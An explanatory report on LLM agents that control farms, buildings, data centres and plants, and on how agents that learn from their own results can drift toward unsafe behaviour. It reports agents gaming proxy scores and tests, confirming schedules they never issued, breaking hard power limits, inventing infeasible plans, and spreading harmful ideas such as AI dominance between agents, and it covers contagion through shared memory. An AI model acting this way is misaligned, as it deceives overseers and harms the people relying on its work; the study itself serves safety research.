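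Six fixed programs turn the day's 15 measurements, such as rainfall, soil moisture and available nitrogen, into short reports for four agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The Manager combines the reports, the Decision Agent picks an action and a dose, and the Revision Agent can raise or lower the dose but can't change the action. A fixed guard checks the result against set limits before anything reaches the field. The Reflection Agent then assesses the outcome and writes separate feedback for each of the other three agents. In one case, a dose of potassium raised the amount available to the plants from 0.138 to 1.284 kilograms per hectare. The Decision Agent then held off on potassium and applied a little nitrogen, which was running low. A season used 964 model calls, or four a day, and about 24 million tokens.

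The main baseline was a policy trained by reinforcement learning for about a million simulated steps, or about 4,000 seasons. It trained only on the weather of 2000 at a location in South Dakota, with one type of soil. Kaushik and colleagues tested both controllers in that setting, and again with the weather of 1984 at a location in southern Belgium and a different soil.

| | South Dakota: LLM team | South Dakota: trained policy | Belgium: LLM team | Belgium: trained policy |
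|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg/ha) | 4,152 | 5,976 | 6,519 | 110 |
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 68 | 554 | 98 | 632 |
| Phosphorus (kg/ha) | 12 | 142 | 16 | 170 |
| Potassium (kg/ha) | 72 | 258 | 100 | 360 |
| Irrigation (cm) | 21 | 141 | 28.5 | 113 |

In South Dakota, the LLM team harvested 69% as much wheat as the trained policy, using about an eighth of the nitrogen and a seventh of the water. Kaushik and colleagues call this competitive, which is generous for a harvest almost a third smaller. Still, many farmers might accept the loss to save that much nitrogen and water. In Belgium, the policy's crop almost completely failed, even though the policy applied more fertiliser than before.

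The trained policy was a weak baseline. Wheat usually needs about half a metre of water over a season, including rain, but the policy added 1.4 metres through irrigation alone. It was also trained on only one year at one place, so nothing in its training rewarded responding to other weather. A policy trained on many years and soils would probably have transferred better.

The LLM team did not face the same shift as the policy, because it had trained on neither site. Its results probably reflect both the daily feedback and what the language model already knew about wheat. Kaushik and colleagues did not run the team without the Reflection Agent, so how much each contributed is unclear. They also give one figure per case, with no measure of how much results vary between runs. The experiment does show that an unchanged LLM team can manage two quite different seasons. But the feedback ended with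 the harvest, and the team would have started a second season with no memory of the first.

*ThermoLLM* similarly relies on short-term experience. At each 15-minute step, the model also receives the temperatures, setpoints and power use from the previous two and a half hours. In a simulated office, it balanced energy use and comfort better than conventional controllers and other LLM methods in all six combinations of climate and season. The paper also cites an earlier LLM heating controller that did better with its own recent history alone than with that history plus expert examples. Data on a building's recent responses seems to be useful, even when the software soon discards it.

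### One real office

Evidence from real buildings is scarce. Of the studies Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, 15 were mainly about control. Twelve of these took place only in simulation, one used archived data from a commercial building, and two came from a real, occupied office. The second of those two papers only reanalyses data from the first, so they report a single experiment.

The controller in that experiment was a model that reads images as well as text. It chose the heating and cooling setpoints using overhead heat maps of the office, occupants' comments and sensor readings. Over two periods totalling about 7.5 weeks, energy use was 47.9% lower than under the comparison control. *ThermoLLM*, which summarizes the same trial, reports that dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3% and that the heat maps did not significantly improve the results.

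Neubauer and colleagues describe the office trials as human-in-the-loop but also say the model issued setpoints in a closed loop, which leaves some doubt about who approved what. They sort every study by who makes the final decision, and name four in which an LLM issued low-risk commands without prior approval. The office trials are not among the four, so under that scheme a person decided on the setpoints or reviewed them. Either way, people were present and could object, and the risk was a stuffy room rather than a damaged chiller. The occupants' comments reached the model through its prompt, so on this description the system was adapting within a run.

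Neubauer and colleagues rate the office system as "near-term", meaning that it has shown it can work but needs more field validation. That seems fair, because seven and a half weeks can't cover a full heating season and a full cooling season, and results from one office may not carry over to buildings with different walls, windows and habits. Savings also depend on how the building was run before. The same review includes an LLM-based controller for a hospital's chillers that saved 1.9% compared with an expert policy. Its developers called this a field study, but Neubauer and colleagues found that the evaluation ran in a simulation calibrated to the hospital's plant. An office with loose settings may have far more to save than a chiller plant that experts have already tuned.

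The review covers peer-reviewed work indexed by the end of March 2026, so it may have missed more recent trials. Its four papers with pilot evidence come from three deployments, and an LLM controlled the heating or cooling in only one of them, the office.

### A scheduler that learned before deployment

The distilled LLM in DCcluster-Opt was trained in advance. Guillen-Perez and colleagues compared it and its reinforcement-learning teacher with a simple rule that sends jobs to the site with the cleanest electricity. All three ran in simulation, with no person approving their decisions. The scores below are for the single distilled LLM, not the team of six agents.

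| Scheduler, three sites | Carbon (tonnes) | Cost | Missed service targets | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 24.63 | $10,131 | 1.33% | 112 |
| Reinforcement-learning teacher | 22.91 | $8,974 | 1.56% | 1,095 |
| Distilled LLM | 22.51 | $8,817 | 1.15% | 355 |

Compared with the rule, the LLM cut emissions by 8.6% and costs by 13% and missed slightly fewer service targets. It also delayed work by about six hours, compared with less than two under the rule. The longer delay probably accounts for part of the savings, since a delayed job can run when electricity is cleaner or cheaper. Such delays would suit overnight model training better than work someone is waiting for.

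The LLM's emissions were 1.7% lower than those of the teacher it imitated, which is odd for an imitator and may be due to chance. In the paper's main comparison, on five sites, a reinforcement-learning scheduler's emissions had a standard deviation of about 2.5% across ten runs. The results also depend on the set-up. In that comparison, the scheduler emitted only about 1% less than the same simple rule, and it missed 25% of its service targets, compared with the rule's 1.3%.

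Guillen-Perez and colleagues then tested the LLM on clusters of five and ten sites without retraining it. Its emissions were about 5% below the rule's on both, and it missed fewer service targets (1.08% against 1.48% on five sites, and 1.19% against 1.95% on ten). An ordinary neural network built for three sites could not run on ten without changes, because the paper's format describes each job with 24 numbers for three sites and 59 for ten. The LLM only needs a longer prompt. A harder test would have compared it with a reinforcement-learning scheduler trained for the larger cluster.

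Adjusting the data centre's cooling saved more energy than scheduling did. A small neural network, with no LLM involved, adjusted the cooling air at each of the five sites and cut total energy use by 11% with the same job scheduler.

### How often the proposals broke limits

An LLM agent can perform well on average and still take a single action that damages equipment. Three studies examined individual decisions in enough detail to show how often agents propose actions they shouldn't.

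Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested an LLM agent on real hardware, a pair of laboratory heaters, and pointed a fan at one of them to imitate a fault. The agent chose the power for each heater to try to hold their average temperature at a target. Automatic checks sent a proposal back if it would not bring the average closer to the target, or if the power fell outside 0 to 0.3 watts. After a fixed number of rounds, the software applied the best proposal it had, without asking a person.

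On the real heaters, with GPT-3.5 as the model, the checks sent proposals back 39 times because of temperature and 20 times because of power. Vyas and Mercangöz timed 53 decisions there, so corrections were routine. The LLM's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback controller, which responds to the size, duration and trend of the error. On a digital twin of the heaters, the average error was 0.62 degrees for the LLM and 0.21 for the PID controller. The LLM's error was therefore about a third larger on the hardware and three times as large on the twin, though Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar. GPT-4o, a stronger model, made smoother adjustments on the twin but had a larger average error than GPT-3.5.

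A decision took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and 12 seconds with the twin. While the LLM revised a rejected proposal, the real heaters kept warming under the previous command, so the readings no longer matched its predictions and it needed more attempts. The twin avoided this problem because it paused while the LLM was running. The LLM also made errors in the physics. It sometimes ignored heat loss, and in one comparison it predicted 309.5 kelvin after 30 seconds, while the physical equations gave 306.2.

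Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested five LLMs on a household task with more room for conflict. An agent had to schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric-car charger against British electricity prices that change every half hour. The prices were real but archived, and the appliances existed only in software. On ordinary days the agents did very well. Over seven days, three of the models ran up bills of £24.63 to £25.00, compared with £24.10 for the mathematical optimum and £51.27 for a timer that starts everything at midnight. (An optimisation program finds the optimum for a day in under a second, so the LLM's advantage is that it can take requests in plain language.)

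The differences appeared when Jonah and colleagues tested scenarios in which cheap schedules conflicted with hard limits. In one scenario, the household could draw at most 9 kilowatts for these appliances. The car charger uses 7.4 and the washing machine 2.0, so they can't run together. GPT-4o-mini broke the limit in every run. Over 13 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved correctly in 92% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86%, Qwen-3 in 72%, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Llama-3.3 in 50%. When no schedule could satisfy a request, Qwen-3 invented a schedule anyway in 7 of 12 runs and Llama-3.3 in 6 of 12. A prompt stressing that limits come before cost helped some models but made Llama-3.3 worse.

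Some failures would be hard to spot from an agent's explanation. Claude and Gemini correctly stated that the car had to be ready by 06:30, then committed to a start time half an hour too late. When agents had to write commands as free text instead of structured function calls, Claude completed only half of its runs. In most of its failures with a single appliance, it confirmed the schedule in fluent prose but issued no command. A plant operator reading such a confirmation would wrongly believe that a valve had moved.

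*From Detection to Action* tests LLM agents on equipment faults in two simulated plants, a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor. The agents receive a structured map of the plant and its permitted actions. Their proposals first run in a simulation, where fixed rules check them. If no proposal passes, a fallback takes over. On the mixing tanks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23.

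An agent's response to one reactor fault is an example of useful adaptation. Deposits build up on the cooling surface, and the temperature keeps rising even with the cooling valve fully open. The agent reduces the flow of chemicals into the reactor, so the reactor generates less heat and makes less product, but the plant keeps running.

On the mixing tanks, GPT-4o-mini switched on every pump and valve the plan required, but it also switched on extra ones. When the main pump was losing performance, 71 of the model's 184 activations were not permitted, because it kept starting that pump when the plan had already routed around it. On the reactor, with the cooling valve stuck almost shut, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs after about two corrections each. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and none of its runs that needed a correction recovered. The simulation also can't test responses to faults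 that engineers have not modelled.

These rates come from particular models, several of them small or already old, and stronger models may do better. But an upgrade could also make the rates worse, as the dual-heater results with GPT-4o suggest. The counts also include proposals that a check caught before they reached any equipment. Jonah and colleagues had no such independent check, and recommend one before any schedule reaches a real appliance.

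### What the agents kept

The studies differ in who or what checked a proposal before it reached the plant, but in all of them the agents adapted using their existing knowledge and the information available at the time.

| Study | Plant | Who approved the actions | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Simulated wheat field | Software only | Feedback within one season |
| *ThermoLLM* | Simulated office | Software only | Last two and a half hours of readings |
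| Office trials, in Neubauer and colleagues | Real office | People in the loop, exact role unclear | Occupants' comments in the prompt |
| Guillen-Perez and colleagues | Simulated data centres | Nobody | Model weights, before deployment only |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Real laboratory heaters and a digital twin | Software only | Corrections within one decision |
| Jonah and colleagues | Simulated appliances, archived prices | Nobody | None |
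| *From Detection to Action* | Two simulated process plants | Software only | Corrections within one fault |

None of these studies involved agents that ran real plants, stored lessons and shared them with one another. Such a test would need at least two plants and enough time for a lesson from one to affect how the other is run. The lack of such evidence is not surprising, since Neubauer and colleagues found no case of sustained LLM operation in heating and cooling.

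Agents that control physical systems could learn faster by sharing lessons. A wheat field produces one harvest a year and a cooling plant goes through one summer, so an agent learning alone would wait a year to try again. Ten farms that pooled their lessons would have ten harvests to learn from each year.

The closest these studies come to sharing is two cases of moving a finished strategy from one place to another. DCcluster-Opt's LLM still beat the simple rule when it went from three sites to ten. The reinforcement-learning policy for wheat performed very well in South Dakota, where it was trained. In Belgium, it kept applying large amounts of fertiliser and water and grew 98% less wheat than it had in South Dakota, a severe case of negative transfer.

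## Can an agent become less safe by learning from its own results?

In software tests, agents that saved what had worked on earlier tasks became less safe: they refused fewer harmful requests, offered refunds that customers had not asked for, and reused tools with security holes. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution, meaning that an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended and sometimes harmful behavior without an attacker's help. The controllers tested on buildings and wheat fields kept little or nothing between runs, so they had little chance to pick up such habits, but a controller that kept its lessons could do so during daily operation.

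### How a good score becomes a bad habit

In the update rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), the feedback r is usually a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people want. For example, software cannot directly measure good customer service or whether a plant is well run, so it records customer ratings for the first, and energy use and a few temperatures for the second. Most of the time, a proxy agrees with the real goal.

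Problems start when an agent tries an action that scores well but doesn't serve the goal, and the software stores it as a success. When a similar task comes up, the software adds that entry to the prompt and the agent repeats the action. The action scores well again, so the software stores another success, even though every component is working as designed.

Shao and colleagues saw an agent become less safe by learning from its own results in a simulated customer service desk that ran for 100 rounds. One language model played customers with complaints and questions, another answered them using its memory of past ratings, and a third rated the answers. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the service agent with ten queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable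 refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

Agents exploit proxies even without a lasting memory. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents raised their score without improving real performance in 73.8% of evaluations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, and the gap between score and performance widened as the agents took more steps. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compared 552 pairs of runs, with and without a prompt that stressed valid results. The prompt reduced the share of runs that took a shortcut only from 61% to 56%, but among agents that took the shortcut either way, it raised the share that openly recognised it as invalid from 9.7% to 26.5%. With a lasting memory, an agent would start its next task with the shortcut already recorded as a success.

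### Memory, weights, tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues tested each part of an agent that can change. To test memory, they had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds and distil strategies from them. They then gave it a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had any memory and 54.4% afterwards. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the replies it gave with memory fell between a refusal and a successful attack.

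A second memory experiment used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had scored well but harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe reply.

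A model can gradually become less safe by training on data it generates itself. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding puzzles, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested gave fewer safe answers after this training, although the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined steadily in two 7-billion-parameter models that they checked every ten steps over 200 steps. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks built from its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

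To test the effect of saved tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive file and could save the program it wrote to do so. The second archive might contain a file path crafted to overwrite system files. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because the saved tool was vulnerable or the agent skipped a check when reusing it. In another test, agents almost never noticed malicious code hidden in public software projects. That test depends on an attacker, so it is weaker evidence about agents learning from their own results.

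In the workflow experiment, the AFlow search program ran 20 iterations to improve how a team solved ordinary programming exercises, starting from a single step that wrote an answer. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them. It refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, compared with 36.3% for the single step. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, so if one of the three complied with a harmful request, it was likely to be selected. A controller that drafted three cooling plans and kept the one with the highest predicted saving would similarly tend to select the plan with the smallest safety margin.

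Shao and colleagues found that simple reminders to be careful helped in every case they tried, but did not restore the original level of safety. For example, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

### What harmless experience teaches

The coding agent's prompt was longer once it had memories, and long prompts can themselves make models behave worse. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this explanation. Seven models collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and then received harmful instructions. All seven became more likely to carry out these instructions on all three benchmarks. In the household, the rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

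Zhao and colleagues then replaced the stored experience with equally long but uninformative instructions. In a web test, GPT-4o had carried out 37% of harmful requests without experience and 51% with it. With the uninformative instructions, it carried out 38%, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase.

The researchers also read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some memories described an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Others contained only general steps for completing tasks, which made the agent more likely to act. In 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly taught the agent the correct output format, so it completed a harmful task it had previously failed. These cases show greater competence more than reduced caution, though the result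 for the household is the same. Storing refusals alongside successes kept the rate of harmful actions down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are procedures an agent saves for reuse. They tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method, all running on the same language model. Each sequence of tasks alternated malicious requests with related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the skill library carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to do harm in the final harmless tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a user has the agent write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent leaks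 the files again.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results because they tested their agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary work. Harmless experience seems to make an agent more willing to do whatever it is asked, while unprompted harm seems to come mostly from experience with malicious tasks.

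Risky requests and bad examples could both matter in a plant. Operators seldom ask for damage, but they do ask for things that are safe on most days and dangerous on a few, such as halving the flow through a pump for the afternoon. A bad example could come from an attacker, or from an engineer who once told the agent to ignore an alarm during a test.

Performance figures may not reveal that an agent has become less safe, because it can complete more useful work at the same time. In the two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm in the final session from 16.0% to 35.3% and the share of useful work completed from 30.0% to 55.3%.

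An agent can learn a dangerous habit even from accurate scores. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents maths problems and let them either use a coding tool, which lost them 0.7 points, or reason unaided, which lost them 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. If the agent can solve an easy problem either way, it scores half a point less by using the tool. On a hard problem, the tool improves the expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 5.0).

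Han and colleagues gave the agents rounds of easy problems and tested them on hard ones. After five rounds, a small model that they had specially trained to use the tool used it on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy had fallen from 59.2% to 45.2%. The same model without the special training lost less accuracy, falling from 54.8% to 50.3%. Skipping the tool was the right choice on the easy problems, but the agents carried it over to the hard ones. Similarly, a cooling controller that can run a simulation before each change might find that the simulation never alters its decision during a mild spring, and stop running it by the first heatwave.

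### Newer models and the objections

Most of the models in the 2025 experiments are now old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 40-case memory test on 11 newer ones, with ten cases in each field. The averages below are over all 11 models.

| Field | Unsafe replies without memory | Unsafe replies with memory | GPT-5.2 with memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with memory |
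|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 50% | 0% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 gave an unsafe reply in every sales and customer service case, despite its greater capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe replies anywhere in the same test, which suggests that susceptibility depends on how developers train a model. But it did worse in other tests. In the same report, it acted unsafely in 40% of the cases that involved reusing its own tools, and in Zhao and colleagues' household test it was among the models that became more willing to do harm.

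The replication is only partly independent, because the two teams share several researchers, the test design and the model that judged the replies. With ten cases per field, even a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The sales figures are also hard to interpret, because 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe replies in 40 to 80% of cases without any memory.

The strongest objection is that the researchers built the conflict between score and goal into the cases. They wrote the memories so that the harmful action had the best record, and defined success in the customer service prompt as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. In one scoring prompt, the simulated customer gives a high mark only if the sales agent lies about a drone. These tests therefore show what agents do once the score and the goal conflict, but give little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use.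 The 100-round service desk is better evidence of how often it happens because its memories built up on their own, but it is a single scenario with one model.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with the same limitation. It gave nine models memories that mixed correct entries with subtly misleading ones, then posed 108 advice questions and 83 tasks with tools, each over three rounds. The agent's replies went into its memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. By the third round of advice questions, this biased feedback had raised the rate of unsafe answers from 55% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 59% to 78% for GPT-5.

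Removing the memory made the advice much safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers in the first round fell from 67.0% to 27.3%. Removing memory made little difference on the tasks with tools, at least for the two models that Xie and colleagues tested with and without it. Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78.3% of first-round cases without memory and 77.1% with it. Its rate rose to 89.2% by the third round in both conditions, so memory did not cause the rise. The later tasks were probably harder.

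The experiments show that misevolution can happen across many models and several ways of learning, but they don't give a rate that would apply to a working controller.

### Why a plant makes false lessons likelier

None of these experiments involved a physical plant, though the simulated household comes closest. There are still good reasons to expect that learning safely is harder in a plant. One is that a meter shows within minutes how much energy a bold setpoint saves, but no instrument records the breakdown that a cautious setpoint prevented. Ordinary metering therefore resembles the biased user in Xie and colleagues' test, since it promptly rewards shortcuts and penalizes caution for using more electricity.

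The situations that matter most are also rare in a plant, so an agent has few chances to learn from them. Suppose an agent finds that it can save power by leaving the backup pump off, and that there is a 1% chance each day of needing that pump immediately. The agent would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without trouble (0.99³⁰), and in that case its memory would hold 30 successes and no failures.

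Mistakes also last longer in a plant. Mao and colleagues started every task in a fresh software environment so that only saved skills could carry over, but nobody can reset a cooling plant between decisions. Heat from the morning is still in the building in the afternoon, so a score for the afternoon's action partly reflects the morning's action. Some effects, such as wear on a bearing, are permanent.

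Sensor readings are another proxy. If a temperature probe beside an air vent represents a whole room, an agent can meet its target by directing cold air at the probe while racks in the far corner overheat. The agent can learn this without any notion of cheating, because doing so earned better scores than the alternatives.

Lessons can also go out of date unnoticed. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge can still look highly relevant to a search, so the software keeps retrieving it. "The towers can reach 21 °C on a dry afternoon" may be true when the towers are clean but false two years later, after scale has built up inside them. They also note that real-world effects are often delayed, so a memory has to link each outcome to an action taken many steps earlier.

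### A false saving at 35.2 °C

An invented example shows how delay alone can produce a false lesson. A group of servers is at 34 °C and has a limit of 40 °C. To save energy, the controller raises the coolant's temperature setpoint. If nothing else changes, the servers will eventually settle at 44 °C, with a time constant of two hours, meaning that they cover about 63% of the remaining distance every two hours. That is slow for servers, which usually respond within minutes, but a large tank of chilled water between the cooling equipment and the servers could cause such a delay. The temperature after t hours is

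T(t) = 44 − 10e^(−t/2)

| Time after the change | Temperature | Result if scored on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 35.2 °C | Safe |
| 1 hour | 37.9 °C | Safe |
| 1 hour 45 minutes | 39.8 °C | Safe |
| 2 hours | 40.3 °C | Over the limit |
| 4 hours | 42.6 °C | Over the limit |

A controller that scores each 15-minute step finds lower energy use and servers 4.8 °C below their limit, so it stores the new setpoint as a safe way to save energy. The servers cross the limit after about 1.8 hours (2 ln 2.5). By then the controller has made seven more decisions, and a system that scores each step separately will attribute the overheating to the latest one. If the controller accepted a batch of computing jobs at 1 hour 45 minutes, it may conclude that the jobs caused the overheating.

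Counting successes might not reveal the error. MemCo counts whole runs, but suppose the software counted each step as a separate trial of the new setpoint and applied MemCo's promotion rule, which has a threshold of 0.35 for the cautious success estimate W. Seven safe readings give W = 0.72. The first reading above the limit lowers W only to 0.59, so the lesson would still qualify for promotion, and other agents could then act on it.

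Scoring over a longer window would fix this case. With a four-hour window, the software would measure 42.6 °C and record a violation. But smaller overshoots take longer to appear, so the window has to suit the plant. Servers heading for 41 °C would cross the limit after 3.9 hours, just inside a four-hour window, while those heading for 40.5 °C would cross it after 5.1 hours, too late to be recorded. Choosing the window therefore requires knowing how slowly the plant responds, which the agent may still be trying to learn.

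Longer windows also allow fewer trials. A day contains 96 steps of 15 minutes but only six separate four-hour periods. Unless the controller holds everything else steady during each four-hour trial, other changes will still obscure the result. The servers also overheat during the trial, so the agent learns accurately but causes the harm it was meant to avoid.

Some errors would go undetected in any practical observation window. A setpoint that is safe through a four-hour trial at night may be unsafe the next afternoon, and pump wear may take months to show. If a fixed rule triggers extra cooling at 40 °C, the record may show an energy saving with no violation, unless the software counts the intervention as a failure. Testing lessons before storing them could catch more errors. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a system that stores a lesson only after trying it on other tasks,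 looking for conditions in which it fails, and checking that it does not make previously successful tasks fail. For the cooling lesson, those tests would have to run for hours of real or simulated time, since a 15-minute test would also end at 35.2 °C.

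## How do errors and harmful goals spread between agents that learn from one another?

The false cooling lesson becomes a bigger problem when it spreads to other controllers, because each one that acts on it could overheat its own servers. Nobody has yet measured how fast a bad lesson spreads between plant controllers. But in 2026 several groups measured how false claims and harmful goals spread between software agents, and in an incident at OpenAI, agents adopted one another's behavior without any researcher arranging it.

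### Messages, shared memory and shared surroundings

An error can spread when one agent messages another. If one controller tells another that a higher setpoint is safe, the second knows the source of the claim and can ask how long the trial lasted. The message also reaches only its recipients unless they pass it on.

Shared memory removes both limits. Every agent whose search retrieves the lesson will read it, including agents installed a year later, and the text may omit both its author and the length of the trial.

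Agents can also influence each other through a shared environment, meaning anything that one agent can change and another can read, such as a log, a file server or a web page. If last month's records contain a mistaken setpoint, a new controller that reads them to learn the usual setpoints would pick up the mistake, even though no agent had offered it as a lesson.

Designers can overlook this route because they don't think of it as communication. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for it in 14 set-ups for testing agents, where many test runs go on at the same time. In one popular set-up, the runs shared a network by default, and a program in one run could read text that another had left. The same attempt failed in a set-up that gives each run its own network. No language model took part, so the check shows that a path existed but not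 whether agents would find it.

A bad lesson can arise through misevolution, without an attacker, but attackers can use the same routes. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which an outsider planted records of invented successes in an agent's memory, and the agent later retrieved and imitated them. In another attack, the outsider got a harmful entry written using only ordinary queries to the agent. In an industrial plant, anyone who can file a maintenance note that the agents read might be able to do the same. The text of a planted lesson looks like the text of a real one, so the reader needs other evidence that the success took place.

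### When an idea grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Wu and colleagues apply this to agents. If all the agents are alike, the number is

R = d × q

where d is the number of other agents that an affected agent reaches before something corrects or stops it, and q is the probability that an agent adopts the idea on meeting it.

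Suppose each agent that adopts an idea passes it to four others. If each of those adopts it with probability 0.5, then R is 2 and the number of new adopters doubles on average at each step (2, 4, 8, 16) until few agents are left to adopt it. If the probability is 0.2, then R is 0.8 and the average number of new adopters shrinks at each step (0.8, 0.64, 0.51). The idea then dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

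Shared memory can spread an idea that would die out if agents passed it on in messages. If 50 controllers read one entry and each adopts it with probability 0.2, about ten adopt it at once, without any of them having to persuade another.

The average of ten may also be misleading. It describes a typical case only if the 50 controllers judge each lesson independently, and controllers that run on the same model with similar instructions don't. In the extreme case, all 50 accept one lesson in five and reject the rest. The average is still ten, but an operator would see nothing go wrong for several lessons and then see every site make the same mistake.

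The value of d also depends on how long an affected agent goes uncorrected. An agent that reaches two others a day will reach four if someone corrects it after two days, but only one if someone corrects it after half a day. If half of the agents that meet the idea adopt it, the earlier correction lowers R to 0.5. An entry in shared memory keeps reaching new readers until someone deletes it.

Wu and colleagues also separate how often a harmful idea starts from how far it then spreads. A controller with six agents that each make a decision every 15 minutes makes 576 decisions a day, or about 210,000 a year. If one decision in 100,000 starts a harmful shortcut, there would be about two a year at a single site and about a hundred a year across 50 sites. A test of a few hundred decisions would probably include none.

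### Ideas bred to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed ideas that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. In their first experiment, six coding agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary instructions, and the sixth had a prompt that promoted an idea and urged the agent to spread it. At first, the sixth agent could only send direct messages. The researchers had another model rewrite the prompts over several generations and kept the ones that spread best. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the idea at the end.

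Harmless ideas, such as a passion for whale conservation, spread in almost every model. One team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing code to translate whale calls. Harmful ideas spread less well. The idea that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini agents that adopted it dropped their tasks and talked of purging colleagues who had not, though they rarely did anything seriously harmful. Most ideas got no further when the agent that first held them could reach only one colleague, who would have had to persuade the rest.

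The second experiment was a chain of meetings. In each one, two agents exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. Many ideas kept spreading over ten meetings, but their content changed. An argument for the rights of AI systems became a general resolve to treat the next agent as a real mind. A claim about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. Ideas that included an instruction to copy them word for word changed much less. A cooling lesson could lose its conditions in the same way, with "safe for two hours on a cool night" becoming "safe".

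The spread also depended on where an agent saved the idea. Agents that saved it in the file loaded into every prompt infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so 17% of the time, and they usually failed because they never mentioned it. At 55%, the number of infected agents grows if each one meets two others. Similarly, a lesson that an engineer copies into the agents' standing instructions will probably have far more influence than one they must search for in a library.

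In the chain, the researchers also tested ideas that called for an action, such as deleting files or running an unknown install script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer and stronger models mostly resist, but an operator would need to test the particular model before relying on that.

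How far the idea spread depended heavily on what agents were doing and what they had read beforehand. Idle agents were the easiest to infect, while busy ones often became absorbed in their work and forgot to pass the idea on. A short paragraph in the standing instructions, warning of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", stopped the spread entirely, even when the researchers evolved new versions of the idea to get around it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. The idea also failed to spread through a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no very successful case on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

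### Taking over a half-finished job

Agents need no persuasion if a harmful idea reaches them as work already under way. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent could do something forbidden, in areas such as refunds, medical privacy and software release. In one version the agent received an ordinary task, and in another it was asked directly to do the forbidden thing. In the version that imitates contagion, the agent took over from a model with weakened refusals that had examined the case and issued the forbidden command. The command had not yet run, and the agent's only new instruction was "Continue".

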